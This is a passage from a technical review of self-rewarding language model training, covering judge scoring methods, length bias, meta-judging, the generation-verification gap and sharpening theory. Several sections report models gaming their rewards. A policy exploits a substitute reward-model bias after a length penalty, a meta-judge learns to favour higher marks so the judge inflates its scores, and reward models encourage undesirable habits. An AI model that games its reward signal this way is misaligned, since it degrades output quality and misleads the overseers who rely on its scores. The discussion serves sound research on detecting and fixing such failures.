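In one example, the task is to write a function that returns the $n$-th Fibonacci number. A correct function scores 0.67 and one that wrongly returns 2 for $n = 2$ scores 0.35, so a self-rewarding loop would label the correct one "chosen". Ties are rare because the score can take any value between 0 and 1, and scoring an answer takes one token of output instead of a paragraph. The method also works without earlier preference training.

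On RewardBench, the eight models' average accuracy ranged from 60% for Gemma-2-2B to 78% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Accuracy also varied widely between subjects. On mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B reached 98%, while the larger Qwen-2.5-7B reached only 56%. Models specialised for mathematics did worse than general ones, perhaps because they had learned to write out long reasoning rather than give one-word verdicts.

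The choice of scoring prompt matters here too. Garg and colleagues wrote separate scoring questions for chat, code, mathematics and safety, and used an automated procedure to select the most effective wording. When they gave Qwen-2.5-7B questions from randomly chosen categories instead, its average accuracy fell from 77.7% to 58.4%. Accuracy on code barely changed, but accuracy on safety fell from 93.2% to 57.9%, and accuracy on mathematics fell from 56.2% to 21.5%, well below guessing. Anyone using the method in a loop therefore has to sort the training prompts reliably by category, which they did with a separate classifier.

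They then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on its own answers to 4,000 prompts, with one round of DPO. Its average over five tests rose from 50.8 (calculated from its five scores; they print 53.5) to 54.4. The same procedure lowered the average to 48.0 with written marks and raised it to 53.1 with an outside reward model. More than half of the method's gain came from AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 68.0% to 78.2%. Each test used 500 questions and each model had one training run, so the small lead over the outside reward model could be chance. The experiment also had only one round, so it can't show whether the score stays reliable as the model changes.

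### Comparing steps in mathematics

A single score for a whole mathematical solution gives little indication of where the solution went wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step. The second test replaced scoring with comparison and whole solutions with single steps, so it is unclear which change matters more. The paper's method uses both.

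Before the loop starts, the model has to learn to write numbered steps and to compare them. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 model divide 28,889 existing solutions into steps. For the comparisons, they trained a separate reward model on PRM800k, a public set of labelled solution steps, and used it to find pairs of better and worse steps. o1 then wrote a judgement and an explanation for each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs where its judgement matched the reward model's regardless of which step came first. This gave about 4,200 judging examples for training and 500 for testing.

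In the loop, the model builds each solution as follows:

1. It writes six candidates for the next step.
2. It compares the candidates in pairs, and each gets a point for every win.
3. The candidates with the most and fewest points become a preference pair, and the solution continues from the winner.
4. If the highest and lowest scores are equal, a script discards the previous step along with its pair, and the model tries that step again.

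DPO then trains the model to make the better step more likely, given the problem and the steps before it. Six candidates form 15 pairs, so an eight-step solution needs at least 120 comparisons. However, the solution can yield eight preference pairs instead of one, and the three rounds used only 400, 800 and 1,200 problems.

The table shows average accuracy on six math tests for models trained on step comparisons and models trained on scores for whole answers.

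| Model and scoring method | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whole answers | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, whole answers | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Step comparisons did better at both model sizes, but two of the six tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 problems. The 72-billion-parameter model solved eight more problems on these two tests at M4 than at M1, which accounts for about four fifths of its average gain. MATH is a much larger test, so the 7-billion-parameter model's result there is stronger evidence. Its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 73.3% with step comparisons and from 69.0% to 70.2% with marks for whole answers.

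The loop did not improve the judge. The smaller model's accuracy on the 500 test comparisons was 57.2% before any training, 92.8% after training on the judging examples and 92.2% after the last round. The reward model and o1 also supplied the labels for this test, so the model had mainly learned to reproduce their judgements. The larger model's solutions on MATH went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became more than 50% longer. The researchers suggest that the judge's preferences contributed to this.

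### Disagreement between a model's own scores

After a round of DPO, a model can score an answer with either a written mark or the implicit reward. The self-consistency study ran the original loop on Mistral-7B for three iterations and checked which answer in each pair ranked higher under each score. The two scores disagreed about half the time, which is the rate expected by chance. The rates were 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% on new pairs, and 50.0%, 48.6% and 48.3% on pairs from the previous round, which the model had already trained on.

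The figures for the older pairs are more surprising, because the implicit reward usually stays close to the labels the model has just trained on. The disagreement therefore implies that the updated judge would reverse about half of the previous judge's labels. The researchers suggest that the judge may have improved, making the old labels obsolete, or may have failed to improve and be producing bad new ones. The RewardBench result for Mistral-7B favours the simpler explanation that its marks may be close to random, in which case no other score would agree with them more than about half the time.

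Their remedy, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), trains the two scores to agree. For each pair of answers, the implicit reward gives a probability $P$ that the first is better, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge gives a second probability, $Q$, which is the probability of the token that names the first answer as better. To reduce the effect of wording and position, the researchers average $Q$ over two prompts and both orders of the answers. They then add this loss:

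$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{1}[P > \tau]\big(D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \bar P) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbb{1}[Q > \tau]\big(D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar Q) + H(P)\big)$$

Each half applies only if one score is confident, meaning it gives one of the two answers a probability above $\tau = 0.7$. That half pulls the other score towards the confident one, which training treats as fixed (marked by the bar). The entropy $H$ is highest at 50%, so including it stops the scores from agreeing by both staying near 50%. DPO uses only the pairs on which the two scores favour the same answer.

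Suppose the implicit reward gives the first answer 0.8 and the judge gives it 0.4. The loss pulls the judge towards 0.8, and DPO skips the pair. If the judge later gives 0.55, both scores favour the first answer and DPO can use the pair. (CREAM, a related method, looks for agreement between successive models instead.)

The researchers compared four ways of labelling pairs for Mistral-7B. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

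| Source of labels | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written marks | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| Outside reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |

With Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR raised the win rate from 22.06% to 35.02%, while written marks raised it only to 24.01%. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed with any method.

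It is less clear that consistency caused the gains. When the researchers repeated the last round on Mistral-7B without the consistency loss, the win rate still rose from 18.49% to 22.69%, and without selecting agreed pairs it rose to 22.43%. SCIR's judge also differs from the one in the written-marks run. It compares answers directly, uses four prompts and relabels pairs throughout training. The researchers report no run with this judge alone. Agreement is some evidence of accuracy, since labels on which both scores agreed were more accurate on RewardBench than those from either score alone. But both scores come from the same model, so they can agree on a mistake.

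The table below lists the model sizes at which researchers have trained with each method, which are not necessarily its limits.

| Scoring method | Model size | Task type | Main known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written marks | 70B; mixed results at 7B–8B | Open-ended requests | Sensitive to wording; many ties |
| Implicit reward | 7B–8B | Open-ended requests, after an earlier round of DPO | Favours long answers; carries over errors in earlier labels |
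| Probability of "Yes" | 1B and 7B | Chat, code, mathematics and safety | Needs a suitable question for each category |
| Step comparison | 7B and 72B | Multi-step mathematics | Many comparisons; judging examples from stronger models |
| SCIR | 7B | Open-ended requests | Both scores can share an error |

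## Keeping answers short and training the judge

Self-rewarding loops often make answers longer. In the original loop, the average AlpacaEval answer grew from 1,092 characters with M1 to 1,552 with M2 and 2,552 with M3. Yuan and colleagues noted that length might explain part of the improvement in win rates.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which Wu, Yuan and colleagues released in 2024 and published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, proposes two fixes. The first favours the shorter of two similarly good answers when building preference pairs. The second trains the model to judge, using its own comparisons of its judgements.

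### How a small preference for length compounds

The judge's preference for length may come from human annotators. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that they may unconsciously associate longer answers with better or more complete ones, and a model that learns from their rankings can pick up the same association. The original loop's marking scheme may add to this preference, because several of its points reward covering more of the question and only the fifth requires an answer without extraneous material.

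Even a weak preference has a clear effect, because the loop pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Suppose the model writes four answers to each prompt, their lengths have a standard deviation of 300 characters, and the correlation between score and length is only 0.2. If both are normally distributed, the expected difference in length between the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ is

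$$\mathbb{E}\big[|y_w| - |y_l|\big] \approx 0.2 \times 300 \times 2.06 \approx 124 \text{ characters}$$

where 2.06 is the expected gap, in standard deviations, between the highest and lowest of four random draws. The chosen answer would be the longer one in about 62% of pairs. With seven answers per prompt, the expected gap is 2.70 standard deviations and the difference rises to 162 characters. Sampling more answers gives a wider choice of quality but also strengthens the preference for length.

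The judge's bias towards longer answers is much the same across thousands of prompts, while the qualities that make an answer good vary from prompt to prompt. DPO can therefore easily learn to make answers longer in general. The next model's answers are longer on average, and the judge again favours the longer ones. If the spread of lengths grows with the average, each round adds more characters than the one before.

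Answers can grow too long even if the judge never changes. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a training loop that used a separate reward model as the judge. Without a length penalty, the model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's by the third iteration, with meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. Its length-controlled win rate was far below its raw win rate.

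### Choosing the shortest good answer

Wu and colleagues treat answers with nearly the same score as equally good, and choose between them by length. If the highest mean score for a prompt is $S_{\max}$ and the lowest is $S_{\min}$, they define two tiers:

$$\text{top tier: } \big[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big] \qquad \text{bottom tier: } \big[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}\big]$$

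The chosen answer is the shortest in the top tier, and the rejected answer is the longest in the bottom tier. The parameter $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the width of each tier as a share of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. At $\rho = 0$, the rule goes back to pairing the best-scoring answer with the worst.

The four answers from the earlier example have mean scores of 4.33 (A), 3.33 (B), 4.00 (C) and 2.67 (D), a span of 1.67 points. With $\rho = 0.25$, each tier is 0.42 points wide. The top tier starts at 3.92 and contains A and C, so C replaces A as the chosen answer if it is shorter. The bottom tier ends at 3.08 and contains only D, which remains the rejected answer. At $\rho = 0.4$, the bottom tier would extend to 3.33 and include B, which would replace D if it were longer. Above $\rho = 0.5$, the tiers overlap, and length can outweigh quite large differences in score.

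A common alternative is to subtract a length penalty from the score. Chen and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ times the answer's length from the implicit reward, and choose the $\alpha$ that brings the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers closest together. They can choose $\alpha$ before training, whereas Wu and colleagues compared values of $\rho$ by training a model with each. Penalties do not always shorten answers much, however. In an iterative DPO run in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a simple length penalty reduced the average length only from 1,709 to 1,689.

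Wu and colleagues tested their rule in the fourth round of a self-rewarding loop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before that round, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 34.87% and a raw win rate of 34.59% on AlpacaEval 2, and its answers averaged 1,967 characters.

| Length control in the fourth round | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\rho = 0$) | 34.68 | 36.11 | 2,063 |
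| $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.49 | 35.37 | 2,005 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.83 | 31.95 | 1,806 |
| Filter on answers over 2,500 characters | 32.90 | 33.33 | 1,982 |

A higher $\rho$ made answers shorter, as intended. It also lowered the raw win rate, because the AlpacaEval judge also favours long answers. The simple filter gave lower win rates than no length control, by both measures.

These results support a weaker claim than that of Wu and colleagues, who call their length control essential. Without it ($\rho = 0$), answers grew by only 5% in the round, and the length-controlled win rate was less than a point lower than with $\rho = 0.1$. The first three rounds of this run also used $\rho = 0$, though the first limited chosen answers to 2,500 characters. Average length stayed between 1,940 and 1,983 characters in those rounds. The original loop lengthened answers far more. One possible reason is that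 Llama-3-8B-Instruct already wrote about 1,900 characters per answer, compared with 1,092 for M1. Another is that in most rounds Wu and colleagues kept a checkpoint from after one or two of the ten passes through the data. They did not test either explanation.

Length was harder to control in the run that also trained the judge. Without length control, the fourth round raised the average answer length from 2,064 to 2,212 characters, and bringing it down to 2,003 required $\rho = 0.4$.

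### Side effects of penalising length

Making answers shorter can make them worse in ways that a win rate does not reveal. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against an outside reward model, using three strengths of length penalty (including zero) with four runs at each. Between no penalty and the strongest penalty, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

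Expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to favour the more confident text that remains. Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases like this, where training against one bias makes the policy exploit another. They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish such a substitution from a successful repair, even if the true quality of every answer is known. A test has to include answers that the policy writes after training, and measure features besides the one the repair targets. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without making the policy exploit another.

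The tier rule may be safer than a penalty, because with a small $\rho$ it only swaps answers with similar scores. But the shortest answer in the top tier could still leave out a necessary caveat. Wu and colleagues report no measure of expressed confidence and no separate test of factual accuracy, so their results can't rule this out.

### Comparing the model's own judgements

In the original loop, DPO trains the model only on answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. Wu and colleagues thought this was why the gains soon level off, so they trained the model's judging too. Besides being the policy and the judge, their model also acts as a *meta-judge*, which compares two judgements of the same answer and picks the better one.

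Each iteration uses 5,000 prompts. The judgement pairs come from the following steps:

1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and eleven judgements of each answer, every judgement ending in a mark out of five.
2. For each prompt, a script selects the answer whose marks have the highest variance, because the judge is least certain about it.
3. The meta-judge compares that answer's judgements two at a time. It sees the prompt, the answer, the marking scheme and both judgements, explains which judgement follows the scheme more accurately, and names a winner. It makes each comparison twice, with the judgements in opposite orders.
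4. A script turns the wins into a rating for each judgement, and pairs the judgement with the highest rating with the one with the lowest.

DPO then trains the model to write judgements more like the chosen one. The procedure takes a lot of computation. Eleven judgements make 55 pairs, so one prompt can require 110 comparisons, and an iteration can require about 385,000 judgements and 550,000 comparisons.

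A meta-judge may favour whichever judgement it reads first. Wu and colleagues therefore give less weight to wins from the favoured position:

$$\omega_1 = \frac{\text{win}_{2}}{\text{win}_{1} + \text{win}_{2}}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{\text{win}_{1}}{\text{win}_{1} + \text{win}_{2}}$$

Here $\text{win}_1$ and $\text{win}_2$ are the total wins for judgements in first and second position. If first-placed judgements win 60% of comparisons, a win in first position counts for 0.4 and a win in second position counts for 0.6. A judgement that beats another in both orders scores 1. If the first-placed judgement wins both times, each judgement scores 0.4, which is a draw. Reversing the order has already cancelled the bias in such a pair, so the weights only reduce how much the draw counts. They can favour one judgement over the other only when one of the two comparisons gives no valid result.

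The ratings are Elo scores, like those of chess players. Writing $B_{mn}$ for the total weight of judgement $m$'s wins over judgement $n$, the Elo scores $\varepsilon$ are the values that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with judgements in place of answers.

The meta-judge also favoured longer judgements, so Wu and colleagues discarded pairs in which the chosen judgement exceeded a length limit. They included judgement pairs in the training data for the first two of the four iterations and trained on answer pairs alone in the last two. They write that the meta-judge's position bias persisted despite these measures and limited further improvement in the third iteration.

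### Gains in the answers

The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.92% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 39.44% after four iterations with judge training. Without judge training, self-rewarding with length control reached 35.49%. The table shows the results for each iteration and how often the judge agreed with human rankings of Open Assistant answers.

| | Win rate, self-rewarding (%) | Win rate, with judge training (%) | Human agreement, self-rewarding (%) | Human agreement, with judge training (%) |
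|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 22.92 | 62.81 | 62.81 |
| After fine-tuning | 25.47 | 25.47 | 63.20 | 63.20 |
| Iteration 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 | 63.04 | 57.73 |
| Iteration 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 | 64.14 | 66.64 |
| Iteration 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 | 60.23 | 63.35 |
| Iteration 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 | 61.48 | 62.96 |

About 2.5 points of the gain came before the loop started, from fine-tuning on the original study's judging examples, which rely on human rankings. The experiment therefore used some human supervision, although the abstract of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that models could improve themselves "without human supervision".

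The timing of the gains also makes it hard to attribute the full four-point difference to judge training. The run with judge training led by only 0.6 points after the third iteration. Most of its lead appeared in the fourth, when the model had not trained on judgements for two iterations. The two runs also used different values of $\rho$ in that iteration, 0.4 and 0.1, though raising $\rho$ to 0.3 gained the self-rewarding run only a third of a point.

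On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without. Each score has a confidence interval of about plus or minus two points. After the third iteration, the run without judge training was slightly ahead. Judge training may well have helped, but with only one reported run of each kind, it is hard to tell how much.

### Whether the judge improved

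With judge training, agreement with people peaked at 66.64% after the second iteration and ended at 62.96%, almost exactly where Llama-3-8B-Instruct had started. Wu and colleagues think the model's own answers had become too different from the human-written ones in the test. Alternatively, training on answers alone may have weakened the judge, since agreement also fell in the third round of the self-rewarding run. The test has 190 prompts with 580 answers, or roughly 600 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points, and the peak may be partly due to chance.

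Wu and colleagues also compared the judge with GPT-4, using answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On 170 pairs where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the final model agreed with it 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a difference of two or three pairs. In another test, each model picked the best and worst of seven of its own answers, as it does in training. GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of the final model's choices with judge training and 64.4% without it. The largest advantage Wu and colleagues highlight is 12 points, from the second iteration of this test with ties left out. By the fourth iteration, it had shrunk to less than one point.

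The meta-judge's own behaviour explains some of this. When two judgements gave different marks, it preferred the higher mark 63% of the time in the first iteration and 98% in the second. When the marks were equal, its preference for the first-placed judgement rose from 48% to 88%. By the second iteration, it was mostly following these two simple rules, which don't depend on whether a judgement is right. The judge learned to give higher marks, and its average on a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two iterations.

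The variance selection probably made this worse. It picks answers that received very different marks from the judge, so a meta-judge that always prefers the higher mark will teach the judge to raise its marks on the answers it marks inconsistently. Marks close to the maximum leave little room to separate good answers from better ones. The judge partly compensated by giving marks such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions asked for whole numbers. Wu and colleagues list score saturation among the method's main limitations, along with ties and limited improvement in judging answers by other writers. They suggest a more detailed marking scheme or direct comparisons as remedies.

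A judge's accuracy on a fixed test does not directly measure this problem. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that a reward signal has to distinguish between the current policy's answers to the same prompt, and those answers change during training. A judge could therefore agree with people as often as before on old answers while becoming less useful for choosing new pairs.

### Who checks the meta-judge?

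If a judge needs checking, so does a meta-judge, and so would any further judge added above it. Wu and colleagues never train the meta-judge directly, so it can improve only as a side effect of training on answers and judgements.

One reply is that the task may become easier at each level. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, just as checking an answer is often easier than producing it. It tested this with people criticising people, people criticising AI and AI criticising AI, and concluded that the hypothesis holds. But an easier task helps only if the model does not make the same mistake at both levels. A model that has learned a false claim can approve an answer containing it, and then approve that judgement too.

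Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, use human experts as the final check. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, they trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reward for matching an expert's score. This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. They therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses as well, trained a meta-verifier on those ratings, and multiplied its score into the reward:

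$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

A correct score with a worthless explanation now earns no reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and scoring accuracy stayed the same. The meta-verifier supplied both the quality ratings and the reward, so the ratings are not independent evidence that the analyses improved.

In the last two iterations, Shao and colleagues replaced human labelling of new proofs with an automatic procedure. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. A proof received a low score only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these analyses. In quality checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

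The method suits proofs because a reported fault is a specific claim, such as "this step divides by zero", which is easier to check than to find. In Wu and colleagues' loop, the meta-judge has to decide whether an answer deserves a 4 or a 5, which is much harder to settle by inspection. Even in mathematics, Shao and colleagues found that a model writing and assessing a proof in one go tended to rate it correct when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

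*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested meta-judges outside training. It measured how often a verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of two answers or padding one of them. Debate between models made verdicts less stable. When a 32-billion-parameter model debated a copy of itself, its consistency after a swap fell from 77% to 70% in the first round, and its consistency after padding from 74% to 65%. Meta-judges were less affected by these biases. One that selected the best of several judgements was about as biased as a single judge, while one that read them all and wrote its own verdict was less biased. However, Ma and colleagues drew the judgements from different models, while the meta-judge in a self-rewarding loop sees only judgements from its own model.

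The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes meta-judging as promising but argues that stacking language models has limited value. Because the models share similar biases, a meta-judge mostly checks whether judgements are consistent rather than whether they are true. The survey also describes ways to bring in outside evidence. For example, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) built some of their judgement pairs by comparing the model's scores with known correct ones, so those pairs needed no meta-judge.

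A more recent approach checks how the scoring changes the policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model read the policy's outputs at intervals during training, look for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and write penalties that a judge then applies to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the benchmark results improved. This method can catch habits that nobody listed in advance, but it still relies on a language model to recognise them. Baldo and colleagues used a separate reward model, and a self-rewarding model might fail to flag habits that its own judging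 had encouraged.

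## Why the loop can improve a model and when it collapses

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that training a model only on its own answers and scores can't add new knowledge. The model can still improve because it may give high scores to good answers that it rarely writes, and training can make those answers more common. The same training makes wrong answers more common if the model scores them highly. If training continues long enough, it can end in *collapse*, where the model gives nearly the same answer every time while its self-reward stays high.

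### The gap between writing and recognising

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to mathematical problems and 40 are right. It then judges them and approves 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy among the approved solutions is 60%, so selection has gained 20 points. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this gain the *generation-verification gap*:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

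Here $f$ is the model that writes, $g$ is the model that judges, $J$ is average quality by a trusted measure, and $f_g$ stands for the answers from $f$ that $g$ selects. In a self-rewarding loop, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If training on the selected answers works well, the next model improves by about the gap.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question. On two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models and the older Llama-2 7B had a gap of zero or less with nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When models gave written scores out of ten, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement also grew with pretraining compute. This fits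 the mixed results of written scores in loops that used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The gap also depends on the task. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.45% of the factual questions in Natural Questions correctly, but selecting among its own answers raised its accuracy by at most 0.28 points. To check a date, a model needs the same fact it needs to answer the question. This may be one reason the original loop did not help on the same test.

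Sudoku should be a better case, because a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in. On 4×4 puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.82%, and selection added 16.99 points. Most smaller models had no useful gap even here. Song and colleagues suggest that these models had seen examples of checking mathematical solutions during pretraining, but not of checking sudoku grids, and could not reason well enough to make up for the missing examples.

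They then trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, for several rounds on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they also measured the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers was right. This share rose from round to round for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the model became more reliable overall but stopped finding some correct answers that it had previously found only occasionally.

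Part of the early improvement came from the models learning to put their answers in the format that the test required, not from their judgement. This is why the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap after one round. A rise in accuracy after the first round is therefore weak evidence that a model judges its own answers well.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term *sharpening* for any process that moves probability towards answers with a high self-reward. Their theorems cover one simple self-reward, the log-probability the model assigns to a complete answer.

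This reward can be useful even though a model already produces its likeliest answers most often. A model writes one token at a time, and choosing the likeliest token at each step does not always produce the likeliest answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.30. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer is the likeliest, at 0.36. A model that always takes the likeliest token starts with A and never produces that answer.

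A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most likely complete answer can require an impractically long search. Huang and colleagues therefore describe self-improvement as a way to save computation, because training lets the model directly produce an answer it could otherwise find only by sampling and comparing many. Once the model gives an answer a probability above one half, choosing the most likely token at each step always produces that answer.

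The effect of a training round is easy to derive. Suppose the update maximises the average self-reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the current model $\pi$. This is the same penalised objective as in RLHF, so the solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $r = \log \pi(y \mid x)$, this gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

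With $\beta = 1$, the update squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If three answers start at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives the second column below. The new model then supplies the reward for the next round, which squares the probabilities again.

| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
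|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

After $k$ rounds, the exponent is $(1 + 1/\beta)^k$. A smaller $\beta$ speeds this up. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent after one round is 11, which would put 99.6% of the probability on A.

The ranking of the answers never changes. Over two rounds, accuracy on this prompt rises from 50% to 87% if A is right, but falls from 30% to 11% if B is right. Across many prompts, complete sharpening raises accuracy only if the leading answer is right more often than a randomly sampled one.

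Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from seven models on six tasks and kept the answer with the highest log-probability. This often worked better than choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning some of the models on answers selected this way also improved them.

Sharpening requires the model's most likely answer to appear among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure how hard this is with a *coverage coefficient*, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the most likely answer. It is 2 if that probability is always 0.5, and 1,000 if it is always 0.001. They prove that, in the worst case, a method that only samples from the original model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Training that deliberately explores unlikely answers can sometimes avoid this requirement.

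### Guarantees for repeated rounds

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this analysis to a loop in which each new model supplies the next reward. It gives the coverage coefficient of the initial model another name, the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model and $y_0^*(x)$ is its likeliest answer to prompt $x$. An update fails on a prompt, in the paper's sense, if the new model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of at most one half. The paper proves that there are hard cases in which no algorithm can push the failure rate of a single update below roughly

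$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from, and "roughly" leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For long answers, $\kappa_0$ can be enormous. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the complete answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. A single round with a few thousand samples could then fail on a large share of prompts.

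The main theorem covers $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its likeliest answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{S + I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad I_T = (1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}\,\sqrt{\kappa_0}$$

The term $I_T$ contains the influence of the initial model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The term $S$ does not shrink with more rounds. The paper concludes that iteration can overcome a poor start, and that this explains why self-rewarding works. The theorem assumes that

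- the models available to training include the exact solution of the penalised objective;
- in every round and on every prompt, the likeliest answer has a probability of at least $c$, and the logarithm of its ratio to the runner-up's probability is at least $\gamma$;
- $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Under these assumptions, iteration adds little. Since $c$ is a minimum that includes the initial model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and the fading term is never larger than the permanent one. Even infinitely many rounds can therefore at most halve the bound that holds after one round. The paper discusses poor initial models for which the fading term dominates, but its definition of $c$ rules them out. The condition on $\beta$ is also strong. With 10,000 samples, $\beta$ would be about 0.01 and the exponent in the sharpening formula about 101, so one exact update would put nearly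 all the probability on the most likely answer unless another answer were almost as likely.

The larger limitation is that the theorem is about the model's confidence and doesn't address whether its answers are right. A model that gives a confident wrong answer to every prompt would satisfy the guarantee, which the paper presents as a safeguard against collapse.

Its self-reward is also a log-probability, so the guarantees don't directly cover a prompted judge. A judge's rewards can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a judge in the three-answer example gives A and B a reward of 0 and C a reward of 2. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities become 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65, making C the most likely answer. A judge can therefore promote an answer that the policy seldom writes, whether that answer is right or wrong. The result depends on the judge's errors, which the theorems do not describe.

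### Confidence and majority votes as rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Unsupervised RLVR replaces the known answer with a signal from the model itself. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards based on such signals on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings separately for each. They trained on about 17,000 mathematical problems and tested on three sets of competition problems. They did not analyse general self-rewarding loops like the original one.

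The majority-vote reward gives a solution 1 if its final answer matches the most common one among the samples, and 0 otherwise. If the solutions that end in the leading answer have a total probability $p$, an exact update changes it to

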